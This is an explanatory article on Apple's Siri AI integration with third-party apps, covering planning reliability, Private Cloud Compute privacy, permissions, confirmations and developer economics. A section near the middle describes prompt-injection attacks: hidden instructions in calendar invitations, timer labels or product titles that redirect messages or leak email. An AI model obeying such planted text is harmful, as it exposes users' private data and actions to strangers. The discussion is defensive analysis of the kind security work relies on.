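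The format follows Agent Skills, a published specification that other AI systems already use. Voorhees compares Apple's version with the skills in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer whom Tsai quotes, had wanted Apple to adopt this format and expects that other agents could read the same files. They could, but to follow the instructions they would also need a way to run the actions mentioned, which Siri gets from App Intents.

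Apple has also written skills for its own apps. The first 27.3 beta contained three, including one with instructions for selecting and editing text in Notes. To shorten the second paragraph of a note, for instance, Siri must find that paragraph and replace it without changing the rest. Viticci noticed that Apple's skills for managing files explain its file actions by comparing them with equivalent bash commands, which programmers type to move, copy and delete files. Language models are trained on a lot of bash, so the comparison probably gives Siri's model a familiar starting point. Although Apple built the planner, the apps and the actions, it evidently still found that the model did better with written instructions.

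A weakness of skills is that their instructions are only advice to a language model, which may misread them or fail to apply them. As Morgan points out, the work still happens in the app intents. A developer who wants to be certain that nobody archives an undelivered order should therefore make the archive action reject any order that hasn't been delivered. This protects the order even if Siri ignores the skill's instruction, which is still useful because it spares the customer a pointless attempt.

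### Sending the sneakers

Apple's example of a complex request is "send my favorite sneakers to my partner", followed by the name of a messaging app. Siri carries it out in four steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

Siri starts by searching for the sneakers, and because the person has named the messaging app but not the shop, it relies on the search to return something from the shopping app. If the shop's developer has not added favourites to the index, the search finds nothing, even if the rest of the app works well with Siri. If the index is out of date, Siri may find a pair that the person has already removed from the list. People also use the word "favorite" loosely. Someone who has marked six pairs as favourites in two shops probably has one in mind, and Siri has to ask which.

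Next, according to Apple's description, Siri works out who the partner is and finds that person in Contacts. This is easy if the owner has recorded the relationship there, but the record may be missing or may still name a former partner. The owner of a small firm might mean a business partner. Even if Siri finds the right person, the contact may list two phone numbers and an old work address, and the messaging app may recognise only one of the three.

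The third step is to transfer the sneakers' details from the shopping app to the messaging app. The shopping app has to export them in a format the messaging app accepts. If it exports only a link, the partner may need an account with the shop to see the shoes. If the two apps share no format, Siri cannot complete the request, even though it has identified the right shoes and the right person. It could type the name of the shoes into a message instead, but that may not be enough for the person who asked.

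Sending the message is technically the simplest step, because Apple has a schema for it and has worked to make it reliable. It is also the step that nobody can be sure of undoing. If the connection fails after the message is sent but before the planner receives confirmation, the planner may try again and send the partner the picture of the sneakers twice. That duplicate is harmless, but the same fault in an action that places an order would cost money.

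Some of these failures are also harder for Siri to detect than others. The planner can easily detect an empty search result or a missing format, and then ask for help or try another way. But if it chooses the wrong partner, the messaging app still sends the message and reports success, so the planner receives no error. Reading each result therefore protects the person much less against actions that succeed with the wrong information than against actions that fail. Siri can guard against these mistakes by showing the recipient and the shoes before it sends anything.

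### How reliable Siri is so far

The models have improved a good deal by Apple's measurements. In side-by-side comparisons on general text tasks, Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7 percent. AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction by roughly another 10 percent in relative terms. The graders judged whether responses followed instructions, were true and were well presented, but a response can meet all these criteria even if Siri performs the action for the wrong contact. Apple's account includes no score for choosing or running actions, although Apple promised a technical report with more benchmarks later in the summer.

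There were also no independent figures when the preview opened. The next day, AI Strides wrote in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026) that the reliability of the new connections in real use was unverified, and called it the decisive test. Reviewers had tried the version Apple released in September, which could use far fewer actions.

Viticci (2026), who relies on AI agents for daily work, gave that version a mixed verdict in *iOS and iPadOS 27* after being unimpressed at first. Viticci calls the underlying models "subpar" beside the competition and sees no prospect of Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. The review still describes Siri AI as "a breath of fresh air" because it is built into the device, can use the owner's personal context and can act in the apps the owner already uses. If that is right, Siri's advantage lies in its access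 to apps rather than in the quality of its reasoning, though planning a request in several steps needs both.

By November, Viticci had used the assistant for two more months. Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) quotes Viticci's conclusion that it had always been "a bit unclear what would work and what would break" inside apps. The July trials with car apps had shown the same inconsistency on a smaller scale, when Siri could read a Tesla's charge through one app but not another. Viticci reasonably took the quick expansion as a sign that Apple had built a flexible planner, which becomes more useful as Apple gives it more tools. Viticci had not yet tested how well the new version performs, but looked forward to doing so over the following months.

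Small error rates matter more as requests get longer. If every step must succeed, and steps fail independently and at the same rate, the chance that the whole request succeeds is the success rate of one step raised to the power of the number of steps. The figures below illustrate this arithmetic and are not measurements of Siri.

| Success rate of each step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 32 steps |
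|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97% |

The sneaker request has four steps. An assistant that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would fail on nearly one such request in five, and most people would stop using it for messages. At 99 percent, it would fail on about one in 25. A request that used all 32 permitted calls would be worth making only if the assistant got each call right about 99.9 percent of the time.

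Real requests may succeed more or less often than this arithmetic predicts. The planner can recover from some errors. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the planner detects half of its failures and retries them once with the same chance of success, the success rate for four steps rises from 81 to about 90 percent. But steps are not always independent. A planner that misinterprets the request at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong outcome.

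Research on AI agents that operate phones gives some idea of how hard these tasks are. *iOSWorld*, a benchmark published in June 2026, tested five leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and a smaller open model, Qwen3.5, on tasks in iPhone apps. Each model attempted the tasks with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus a structured text description of the screen. The models worked as a person does, by tapping, typing and looking at the result, and had at most 50 steps for each task. GPT-5.4 Mini, one of the five leading models, also judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Its verdicts on 128 attempts agreed substantially with those of people, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

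With screenshots alone, the five leading models completed between 20 and 29 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 28 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 26. The two Claude models' scores came largely from tasks within a single app, which suggests that tasks across several apps, like Apple's sneaker example, were harder for them. The structured description helped the stronger models.

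These scores are a poor forecast for Siri AI. The benchmark did not test Apple's models, and the companies whose models it did test have since released better ones. Siri also calls actions that developers have declared instead of looking for the right button. But the comparison helps explain why Apple chose this design. The Anthropic and OpenAI models took 42 to 45 steps per task on average. By the simple arithmetic above, a 97 percent success rate per step gives about a 27 percent chance of completing 43 steps without error, and an 89 percent chance of completing four. An app intent can replace a dozen taps with one call, which leaves fewer chances for error. Step counts are only part of the explanation, since Gemini 3 Flash needed 21 steps per task and scored about the same as the Claude models.

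For now, developers do most of the work of testing how well Siri performs. Apple introduced an Evaluations framework in June, and its training session on schemas covered tools for testing an app's connection to Siri. The preview added Siri Evaluations to these tools. Voorhees reports that the Xcode beta includes skills for coding agents, so a developer can have an agent add Siri support to an app and then test it.

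Developers will need to run more tests than they might expect. Suppose the parcel app's developer tries 20 differently worded requests and Siri handles them all correctly. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent. The developer would need about 300 successes without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is at least 99 percent. The test requests would also have to resemble what customers say, including vague and half-finished requests, which are hard to invent.

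Requests that involve several apps are the hardest to test. The shopping app's developer can check that Siri finds the right sneakers and exports them properly, but cannot try every messaging app a customer might name or control how those apps' developers describe the action for sending something. Only Apple can see how well the planner handles all these combinations.

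## Permission, privacy and protection against misuse

Suppose the parcel app's customer tells Siri, "Find out when the kettle is coming and tell Sam in Chatter," a hypothetical messaging app from another company. Siri has to read the delivery time from one outside app and pass it to the other, and some of the data may travel through a data centre that Google owns.

| Step | Data involved | Where the work happens |
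|---|---|---|
| Find the order and Sam | The Spotlight index and Contacts | The phone |
| Choose an action | The request, descriptions of the available actions, details of the order | Private Cloud Compute, possibly in Google's cloud |
| Look up the arrival time | The order's identifier | The parcel app and its company's server |
| Write the message | The arrival time and Sam's name | Private Cloud Compute |
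| Send the message | Sam's contact details and the finished text | Chatter and its company's server |

When it announced Siri AI, Apple (2026) said that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, which Siri uses to find actions, work entirely on the device. The phone searches them and sends the model only part of what it finds. Apple says that the device identifies the data a model needs, but does not list what each request contains. The entries for Private Cloud Compute are therefore inferences from how the planner works.

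Because "track delivery" is a custom action, the request goes to Private Cloud Compute, and to the part of it hosted in Google's cloud if the request needs Apple's most capable model. 9to5Mac reported that iOS 27 shows a pop-up asking permission for this. Google's machines then process the data, but Apple designed the system so that Google's staff cannot read it.

Each app company sees only part of the request. The parcel company learns that its customer looked up the kettle, as it would if the customer had opened the app, but not that Sam wanted to know. Chatter's company receives the message but cannot see the order. If Chatter encrypts messages end to end, its company cannot read the text either, although Private Cloud Compute has already processed it because Siri wrote it there.

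### How outsiders can check Private Cloud Compute

Most online services ask customers to trust that staff will not misuse their data, and customers have no way to check. Apple wants its own promise to be checkable. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation: a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical barriers protect the data, not just company policy.
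- No privileged runtime access: nobody has a special way into a running server, including Apple's own engineers.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one person's requests.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can confirm that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Verifiable transparency allows outsiders to check the rest. Apple publishes the software that runs on the servers. Each server produces an attestation, a signed record from its hardware of which software it is running. The phone trusts a server only if Apple has cryptographically approved that software. Researchers can therefore study the same software that handles real requests. To start saving people's requests, Apple would have to publish software that does so, and researchers could find it.

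This is harder to guarantee in Google's cloud. Apple designed the chips in its own data centres, but on Google's machines it relies on hardware from Nvidia, Intel and Google, any of which could be flawed or arrive with a tampered part. Apple therefore keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, and it can add entries but not alter old ones. For parts that could leak data, the attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one compromised chip should not be enough to fake it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by two Google engineers (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), also describes the platform as joint work between the companies.

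The checks have limits. Apple promises to publish programs as binaries, the form a computer runs, which are much harder to study than the source code programmers write. Researchers may also miss a flaw. To help them, Apple offers research tools and access to live servers through its bounty programme, which pays people who report security problems.

The Google-hosted servers also started with fewer protections than Apple describes for the finished system. Apple wrote in June that they would gradually reach full protection over the summer, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. But in a press release that month, Apple also said outside experts could verify its privacy promise "at any time", which was reasonable for the older servers but premature for the new ones.

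The phone's owner can make a simpler check by turning on logging and later exporting Apple's report, a file that lists the requests the device has sent to Private Cloud Compute. The report could show that the kettle request left the phone, but not what the parcel company did with the lookup on its own server.

### Data outside the promise

Apple's guarantees for Private Cloud Compute do not cover the servers of outside apps. When Siri uses such an app, the app's own terms and privacy policy apply, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. A parcel company, for example, could keep a record of every lookup for ten years, and Apple's guarantees would still hold.

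An app may also pass data to another company's AI model. Apple tells developers that its guarantees do not carry over when this happens, and that developers should disclose the arrangement to users. The guarantees also do not carry over to Apple's optional ChatGPT extension. If people sign in with their own ChatGPT account, OpenAI may log their requests and attachments and use them to train its models, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*.

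Apple collects some information about requests to Private Cloud Compute, such as their approximate size, the features involved and how long they took. Apple says this information does not include the content of the requests and is not linked to the person's Apple Account.

Apple's September statement on Apple Intelligence leaves unclear whether the company keeps any transcripts of Siri AI requests outside Private Cloud Compute. In it, Apple says that Private Cloud Compute retains nothing, but does not mention transcripts. Its February 2026 policy for Siri, which predates Siri AI, allowed it to keep transcripts of requests for up to two years under a random identifier, and a small reviewed subset for longer.

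Conversations also remain on the owner's devices. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* describes a chronological archive, synced from phone to Mac, of the writer's "late-night curiosities" and half-formed thoughts. Owners can set this history to expire. Otherwise, a flatmate who borrows an unlocked Mac could read it despite Apple's server protections.

It is also unclear how assistants handle messages from secure chat apps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tried to find out what Apple Intelligence and Google's Gemini do with these messages when they read or summarise notifications. It could not get answers as clear as it wanted, and blamed poor documentation. Sam may have chosen Chatter for its encryption, but cannot control which assistant the customer uses to read Sam's reply.

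### Permissions and confirmations

Siri can run only the actions that an app's developer has declared. If a parcel app offers no action for changing a delivery address, nobody can use Siri's connection to the app to redirect a parcel.

The phone's owner then decides which apps Siri may use. In the July trial with the Tessie car app, Siri asked for permission before it read the battery level. Apple's February policy describes a "Use with Siri Requests" switch for each app, and another that stops Siri learning from what the owner does in the app. AiSeek's *iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026) reports that iOS 27.2 added an option to exclude apps from Siri's access.

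These settings apply to a whole app. A customer who wants Siri to track parcels but never reschedule them relies on the developer to have added suitable checks. Organisations face a similar problem. An Apple product manager told administrators on Apple's developer forum that they cannot restrict Apple Intelligence to features that run on the device, though they can turn off individual features and restrict apps. A law firm that wants to keep client data off outside servers must work out which features send data there.

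People may also use Siri AI without meaning to. In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27*, Klosowski (2026) points out that Apple has combined Siri with Spotlight search, so someone who pulls down on the screen to look for an app now opens Siri as well. Klosowski, who writes for the EFF, considers the new Siri far more powerful than the old one but says this comes "at the cost of deeper access".

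Once Siri has access to an app, the main safeguards are confirmations and rules for locked devices. Apple's June training session *Secure your app* explains both. Before Siri runs an action, a separate part of the system estimates the risk, based on what the action does and the state of the system at that moment. Deleting something or sending data out is riskier than setting a timer. The state of the system presumably includes whether Siri has just read text from an outside source. If the risk is high, the system asks the person to confirm and runs the action only if they do.

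Siri may not ask for confirmation before every deletion. Apple's engineers said only that the system is more likely to ask before risky actions. Another Apple engineer, answering a question in Apple's *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, wrote that Siri "may" confirm them. TWiT's podcast summary goes further and says that destructive actions "always" prompt for confirmation.

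Custom actions need more care from the developer. In the June design, an action's risk rating comes from its schema. Sending the message to Sam fits a schema, so it has a rating. Changing the delivery day does not, and the engineer on the forum told developers in this position to request confirmation in their own code. Apple gave that advice before Siri AI accepted custom actions, and may have extended automatic confirmation since then, but a careful developer would still add the request:

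```swift
struct ChangeDeliveryDay: AppIntent {
    static let title: LocalizedStringResource = "Change Delivery Day"
    static let authenticationPolicy: IntentAuthenticationPolicy =
        .requiresAuthentication

    @Parameter(title: "Order") var order: OrderEntity
    @Parameter(title: "New day") var day: String

    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
        try await requestConfirmation(
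            dialog: "Move \(order.contents) to \(day)?")
        try await OrderStore.shared.move(order.id, to: day)
        return .result()
    }
}
```

If the customer says no, `requestConfirmation` stops the code before the line that moves the delivery. The developer can also limit the confirmation request to certain conditions. Apple lets developers record who owns each shared item, so that Siri can ask before it deletes something that belongs to the whole family.

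Custom actions can also cost people money. Apple's November announcement, which Tsai quotes, gives placing an order as an example. In the June session, an Apple engineer building a demo app for tea drinkers said its ordering tool "makes me very nervous" and set it to require confirmation every time.

The `authenticationPolicy` line in the code requires the customer to unlock the phone before Siri can move a delivery. Siri answers from the lock screen, which is convenient while cooking but also lets a thief talk to it. Apple sets a default rule for any action that fits a schema. The developer can make that rule stricter, but the app will not build if they try to weaken it. For a custom action, the developer chooses the rule and may forget to set one.

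### How a stranger's text can become an action

A language model receives both the user's request and the content it is working on as text, so it can treat a sentence in the content as an instruction from the user. This is called prompt injection. Apple's engineers gave the example of a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to delete the user's data. Anyone can send an invitation, and an assistant may read it during a routine task such as looking for a free afternoon.

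An attacker may change the details of an action the user requested, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. Or the attacker may cause a different action. In another of Apple's examples, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant instead opens a web page that passes the email to the attacker.

Apple's engineers used a test from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security. By this test, an assistant is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content from people the user has no reason to trust, and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The kettle request meets all three conditions. Siri can see the customer's orders, reads a product title that the seller wrote, and can send a message. Apple broadens the last condition to cover any action with side effects, because an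 attacker can also do harm by deleting files or spending money.

Siri was exposed to this risk before November, because Mail and Messages are full of text from strangers. Opening it to every app adds more places where an attacker can leave text and more actions that text might trigger. Five apps that contain strangers' text and four that can send something or spend money make 20 possible pairs, and doubling both numbers makes 80. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, but developers cannot test them all because they do not know which other apps their customers have.

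In the preview, a custom action is available only when something connects its app with the request, so a malicious sentence in an email should not be able to reach every custom action on the phone. The rule helps less when a request involves several apps, because the custom actions of all of them are then available.

Even harmless actions can help an attacker. Apple's engineers gave the example of a timer, which can have a text label. An attacker who controls the label can leave an instruction there, and Siri will read it when the person later asks which timers are running. Apple's system can therefore require confirmation even for timers.

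Researchers at RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, manipulated an earlier on-device Apple model in 76 of 100 tests, according to Apfelpatient, a German-language Apple site. Particle News' *Researchers detail prompt injection attack that bypassed Apple Intelligence safeguards* adds that they told Apple about the attack in October 2025, that Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4, and that the researchers knew of no real attacks.

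The result shows that Apple's filters could fail often against skilled attackers, but it is not a failure rate for Siri AI, because Apple has since changed both the models and the defences. The figure also measures only how often the researchers could control the model, whereas an attack on Siri would also have to get past any confirmation. AppleInsider's *On-device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* explains that the finding still matters because Apple has built the assistant into the operating system, where one successful attack can affect several apps.

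NowSecure's *iOS 27 security* (2026) explains that keeping the model on the phone makes leaks less likely but does not prevent prompt injection, because the model can still follow instructions in a malicious file or message.

### Careless and misleading apps

Some risks come from the apps themselves. The parcel app's developer might write an action for personal use during testing, mark it as a tool and forget to remove it. That action may return a customer's full address history, yet never appear on the app's own screens. NowSecure's *What AppSec teams need to know about App Intents, Siri AI* (2026) advises companies to list every action their apps expose and note which require a confirmation or an unlocked phone. NowSecure sells security testing for mobile apps, so it benefits from such worries. But the advice is sound, and Apple's engineers also told developers to review how their actions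 behave on a locked device.

Traditional app testing misses some of these mistakes. A tester usually opens the app and goes through its screens, where a warning may appear before anything important happens, but Siri skips those screens. If the parcel app checks whether a parcel has left the warehouse on its order page, but not in the code that changes the delivery day, a customer could use Siri to make a change that the app would normally refuse.

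A dishonest developer is harder to guard against. Siri chooses custom actions based on descriptions that the developer writes, so a developer could describe an action as "Summarises a document privately" and then send the document to a company that sells data. The developer could also use an app skill to steer Siri towards their own paid service when a free action would do. In the June session, Apple's engineers discussed outside attackers who try to exploit an honest app, but not developers who mislead Siri on purpose.

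Schemas help a little here because Apple defines the action, but the developer still writes the code behind it. A messaging app that adopts Apple's schema could copy every message it sends. Apple reviews apps before accepting them into the App Store, so it may catch such behaviour. Until Apple publishes its policies for Siri AI experiences, developers cannot know how closely reviewers will compare an action's description with what the action does.

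### How far the safeguards go

Apple calls Siri "the world's most private digital assistant" and cites privacy and security as its reasons for not releasing Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. Its case is strongest on who can read people's data, because researchers can inspect the software that runs on Private Cloud Compute.

But private processing does not stop an assistant from acting harmfully. If a malicious product title causes Siri to message the customer's address to a stranger, the stranger will still have the address even if Private Cloud Compute deletes every trace of the request. The limits on Siri's actions matter more than server privacy for this kind of misuse. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* notes that each new ability also adds to the personal data that Apple's design has to protect.

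An assistant that uses declared actions has an advantage over one that operates the screen. An assistant that can tap any button can do almost anything its owner can, including things no developer intended for it. The TWiT summary makes a similar comparison with services that ask for broad access to people's data. But the advantage shrinks as apps declare more actions. A phone with 50 connected apps and ten actions in each gives Siri 500 actions, some of which will spend money or delete things.

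Confirmations add protection that does not depend on the model's judgement. Ordinary software stops the action until the user agrees, so the attacker has to fool the user too. *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, by Crosley, describes this as the core of Apple's approach, in which fixed rules come first and measures that rely on the model reinforce them. One such measure marks outside text as untrusted before the model reads it. Apple's engineers admitted that a clever attacker may get around the marking, and described prompt injection as an unsolved research problem.

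People stop reading confirmations, which weakens them as a protection. Someone who sees ten prompts a day will see 3,650 in a year. If one of those comes from an attack, a person who approves everything will be right 3,649 times and will have little reason to change the habit. Apple's engineers did not discuss this problem in the June session. Their system asks only when the risk is high, which should reduce the number of prompts but may also let some harmful actions go ahead without one.

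The prompt also needs to show the message and the recipient, as in "Send 'The kettle arrives Friday by four' to Sam?", along with Sam's number when there are two Sams. If it shows only "Send message?", the customer can't notice that an attacker has changed the recipient. Developers write the prompt's wording for custom actions, so its quality will vary from app to app.

Siri could skip the prompt for some actions if people could easily reverse them. Apple lets developers add an undo option to an action, which would suit the parcel app's option to archive old orders. The customer could archive 30 orders without answering any prompts and restore them if Siri picked the wrong ones. Siri would then prompt only for actions that people can't reliably reverse, such as sending a message or paying for an order.

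## What developers gain and lose when Siri carries out their apps' actions

When a customer asks Siri to reschedule a delivery, Siri picks the app and the action, and the app's code does the work without opening the app's own screens. On some days, the customer may see nothing of the parcel app except a question such as "Move the kettle to Friday?" Commentators call an assistant in this position an action layer because it stands between people and their apps. They argue that people will come to depend on the assistant, and that an app it can't use will lose customers to one it can.

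Before Apple announced Siri AI, Blake Crosley, who makes a water-tracking app called Water, argued in *App Intents Are Apple's New API to Your App* that an app without app intents is "invisible to Apple Intelligence", which will send requests from the app's customers to a competitor. Crosley gave the example of asking an Apple Watch, in February 2026, to log eight ounces of water while working with both hands under the kitchen sink. The watch recorded the drink and announced how much was left to reach the day's target.

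The kitchen test supports only part of this argument. It showed that an app can do useful work without opening, but not that Siri picks the app, because all three phrases Crosley had registered for the action included the app's name, Water. In the preview, people can leave the name out more often. But when a custom action is available because its app is already on screen, the person has still chosen the app. The argument is most convincing for requests that several apps could handle, such as "send a message to Mary".

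People can still open an app themselves, so calling it "invisible" is also too strong. Willison noted in June that AI models able to read the screen could spare developers from writing special code for Apple Intelligence. Siri may therefore answer questions about an open app even if its developer has done nothing to support this. But Siri still needs the developer to declare an action before it can carry it out in the app.

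### Will every app have to take part?

TWiT's *MacBreak Weekly* (2026), a podcast about Apple, discussed the question on 10 November 2026. Leo Laporte and Andy Ihnatko hosted the episode, and their guests were Shortcuts expert Matthew Cassinelli and Doc Rock. TWiT's AI-generated written summary, which a person reviewed, predicts that full support for Siri AI "will likely become a baseline expectation", but it doesn't attribute the prediction to anyone on the panel. It does credit Cassinelli with explaining how far the change goes beyond what Apple offered before, and with the advice on choosing actions.

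Cassinelli had discussed the same subject in September on another TWiT podcast, *Intelligent Machines*. According to TWiT's *How Apple's Siri AI Upgrade Changes App Automation Forever* (2026), also AI-generated and human-reviewed, Cassinelli stressed that Siri AI is only as powerful as the actions developers supply. Apple therefore depends on developers too. If no taxi company declares a booking action, Siri can't book a taxi. The taxi company with the most customers can therefore ask Apple for better terms than a small one could.

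The September summary also names Instagram and Overcast, a podcast player, among the apps that will need to keep up. People mostly listen to podcasts while doing something else, so starting an episode by voice makes Overcast more useful. Instagram, however, makes its money from ads people see while scrolling, so its owner would gain little from a request such as "tell me if my sister has posted anything", which Siri could answer in one sentence.

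According to the November summary, the panel also agreed that the technical foundations for a more autonomous Siri now exist. This fairly describes what developers supply, because an agent needs declared actions and searchable content whether it or a person starts the task. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported two days before the episode that Apple was exploring a more capable Siri. More autonomy would strengthen the action-layer argument, because if Siri detected a flight delay and rebooked the taxi without being asked, it would have to choose the taxi app itself.

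### What developers welcomed and what they predicted

Most of the developers whose reactions Tsai collected were delighted. Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that Apple had implemented "exactly what I was looking for", Greg Pierce thought the news sounded "amazing", and Anders Borum said Apple had done "the obvious (if hard) thing". Morgan had believed that Siri under the old system "was, unfortunately, always going to remain *Siri*", and said the new direction was the first that made complete sense.

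These developers praise the design, but none of them predicted how many apps would take part or how often people would use the result. They sell their own software, usually alone or in small companies, and follow Apple's programming tools closely. Morgan's basketball app already had suitable actions and needs only a small addition to offer them to Siri AI. A developer at a supermarket or a social network has more people to persuade, including those who sell the company's advertising.

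Ryan Jones, who makes the flight-tracking app Flighty, called Apple's presentation a "cleanup lap" in Sources' *The post-WWDC super nerd convo*, from June. But he thought the new Siri had an advantage no rival could match, because it can search the messages, photos and voicemails on a person's device. Outside apps can benefit when Siri uses that information to fill in the details of an action. For example, a traveller could ask Siri to add "the flight my brother mentioned" to a flight tracker without the tracker's developer needing access to the brother's message.

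The same advantage makes Siri a competitor. If the departure time is in the traveller's email, Siri can answer "When do I fly?" without opening a flight tracker. To be worth paying for, the tracker then has to offer something the email lacks, such as an early warning of a delay.

Rui Carmo, writing from the EU, called Apple's announcement "highly disingenuous", but he was objecting to the lack of access rather than the design. Siri AI isn't available on iPhones in the EU, which also matters to developers elsewhere. If 40 percent of an app's customers use it on iPhones there, supporting Siri AI can benefit at most the other 60 percent.

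Willison was sceptical for a different reason. Apple had promised a smarter Siri in 2024 and failed to deliver it on time, so Willison judged the June 2026 features feasible but wanted to see them working before believing in them. Apple has since released the assistant, but customers cannot yet use any of the connections that the November preview allows. The only sign of adoption so far is therefore enthusiasm from the developers most likely to adopt.

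### A shop that earns from browsing and advertising

In its announcement, Apple promised businesses "new ways to reach and serve their customers". But a shop can earn less from customers it serves through Siri. Suppose an online shop earns $10 on each pair of sneakers. A customer who buys a pair in its app also sees advertisements that earn the shop 20 cents, and one customer in ten adds socks that earn it another $3. An average order in the app therefore earns the shop $10.50. The same order through Siri earns $10, because the customer sees neither the advertisements nor the socks.

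To make up this difference, the shop needs only one extra order for every 20 that move from the app to Siri. People may well buy more when ordering takes one sentence.

It is more of a problem for a shop when Siri answers the questions customers ask before a purchase. Suppose 100 customers want to know whether a sold-out pair of shoes is back in their size, and it isn't. If all 100 open the app to check, the shop earns $20 from advertising, and perhaps five of them buy a different pair, bringing in another $50. If Siri tells all 100 that the shoes are still sold out, the shop earns nothing, even though its customers get their answer faster.

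The shop therefore has good reason to let Siri track orders and arrange returns, since the customer has already paid and a quick answer may prevent a call to customer service. For requests about products, it might prefer an action that opens its app on the right page. Crosley advises developers to skip an intent if all it can usefully do is open the app. That is sensible for a water tracker, but this shop earns part of its money from visits to its app.

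The shop also has to decide what to put in the Spotlight index, because Siri can answer from indexed content without running the shop's code. If it indexes the names of a customer's favourite shoes, Siri can find those names and send them to a partner, as in Apple's example. If it also indexes sizes and prices, Siri may answer questions that the customer would otherwise have opened the app to answer.

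A shop also learns less from these requests. In its own app, it can see that a customer looked at six pairs, sorted them by price and bought the second cheapest. When Siri places the order, the shop's code receives the chosen pair and the size. The shop doesn't learn which words the customer used or which other shops' products Siri found, so it has less information to help it decide what to stock.

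Competition may push the shop to join anyway. In a hypothetical example, two similar shops each get 100 orders a day, and 20 of each shop's customers would switch if the other shop worked with Siri and theirs didn't. For simplicity, a shop that joins gets all its orders through Siri. The table shows each shop's daily earnings.

| | Shop A earns | Shop B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither works with Siri | $1,050 | $1,050 |
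| Only A works with Siri | $1,200 | $840 |
| Only B works with Siri | $840 | $1,200 |
| Both work with Siri | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each shop earns more by joining, whatever the other does. But if both join, each earns $50 a day less than if neither had. Siri support could become a baseline expectation this way without making the shops any richer. Their customers would benefit from quicker orders, and Apple would benefit from a more useful phone.

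With these figures, both shops do better by staying out if fewer than about five in every 100 customers would change shops to use Siri. People don't often leave a shop that has their size, address and loyalty points just because it doesn't work with Siri. Switching is easier between apps that hold little of a customer's history, such as two taxi apps.

### A utility that earns from subscriptions

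People who pay $20 a year for a water tracker want a reliable record of what they drink and don't want to spend time in the app. If they can log a glass by voice, they will probably forget fewer glasses and find the record more useful. Crosley needed only 80 lines of code for this, so it took little effort to try.

Even so, a subscription business needs some of its customers' attention. Suppose the tracker has 1,000 subscribers, and easier logging raises the number who renew each year from 600 to 660. It also has 10,000 free users, and 2 percent of those who see its upgrade offer subscribe. If 3,000 of the free users log everything through Siri and never see the offer, the tracker loses 60 new subscribers, which cancels out the gain in renewals.

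The developer could solve this by making voice logging part of the paid version, since the action runs the app's own code, which can check for a subscription before recording anything. When Apple publishes its policies for Siri AI experiences, it will need to make clear how far Siri's reply can go in promoting an upgrade. The reply may have little room for promotion anyway. Crosley rewrote the app's spoken replies in the fourth week because people listening in a car or through earphones needed something as short as "8 oz logged. 32 oz to go."

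A subscriber who never opens an app may also wonder why they are paying $20 for it. Siri can show a panel with its answer, and a chart of the week's drinking there, in the app's familiar colour, would at least remind the customer which app kept the record.

An app can also lose requests to Siri itself, as Crosley found. At first, Crosley gave Siri only one action in Water, for logging a drink. When people asked how much they had drunk that day, Siri tried to answer without the app's data. Crosley now thinks the app should have had four actions from the start, including one for checking progress and one for changing the daily goal.

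Even if the developer adds those actions, Siri may still answer some requests without the app. Water can also copy each drink to Apple's Health database, and since the second 27.3 beta Siri can use Health data, so it may be able to report the day's total without running any of Water's actions. The customer would still get the right answer, but the developer would lose another chance for the customer to notice the app.

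Some apps have little to gain or lose. Crosley considers an intent worthwhile when it matches a sentence a person would actually say. In Crosley's example, a photo editor's developer can leave out the action of blurring one layer by an exact amount, because nobody would naturally ask for that aloud. By the same test, the water tracker and the parcel app fit Siri well, and a 3D drawing program fits it badly.

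### How Siri chooses between competing apps

Siri finds actions in the apps on a person's device, so supporting it does not by itself introduce an app to someone who has never installed it. Developers still have to win those customers through the App Store, advertising or word of mouth. But Siri can remind people of apps they already have. Many people have dozens that they rarely open, and one whose content turns up in a search may get used again.

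Apple's engineers explained that when several installed apps could handle a request that fits a schema, Siri can choose an app based on the person's past use. This favours apps that are already popular. If someone has sent thousands of messages in one app and then installs another, "message Mary" will keep going to the first. The new app gets the request only if the person names it or sends enough messages in it by hand to change the pattern.

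Crosley expected a different advantage to go to developers who declare their actions first. Apple's system would build up a preference for their apps, and hydration apps that arrived in 2027 would struggle to catch up. Crosley presented this as a personal reading of Apple's direction and compared it with earlier Apple features that had rewarded early adopters. The engineers' explanation suggests a smaller benefit. If past use determines which app Siri chooses, an app that joins late can still come first if its customer opens it every day. The early app would gain mainly in the months before its rivals work with Siri.

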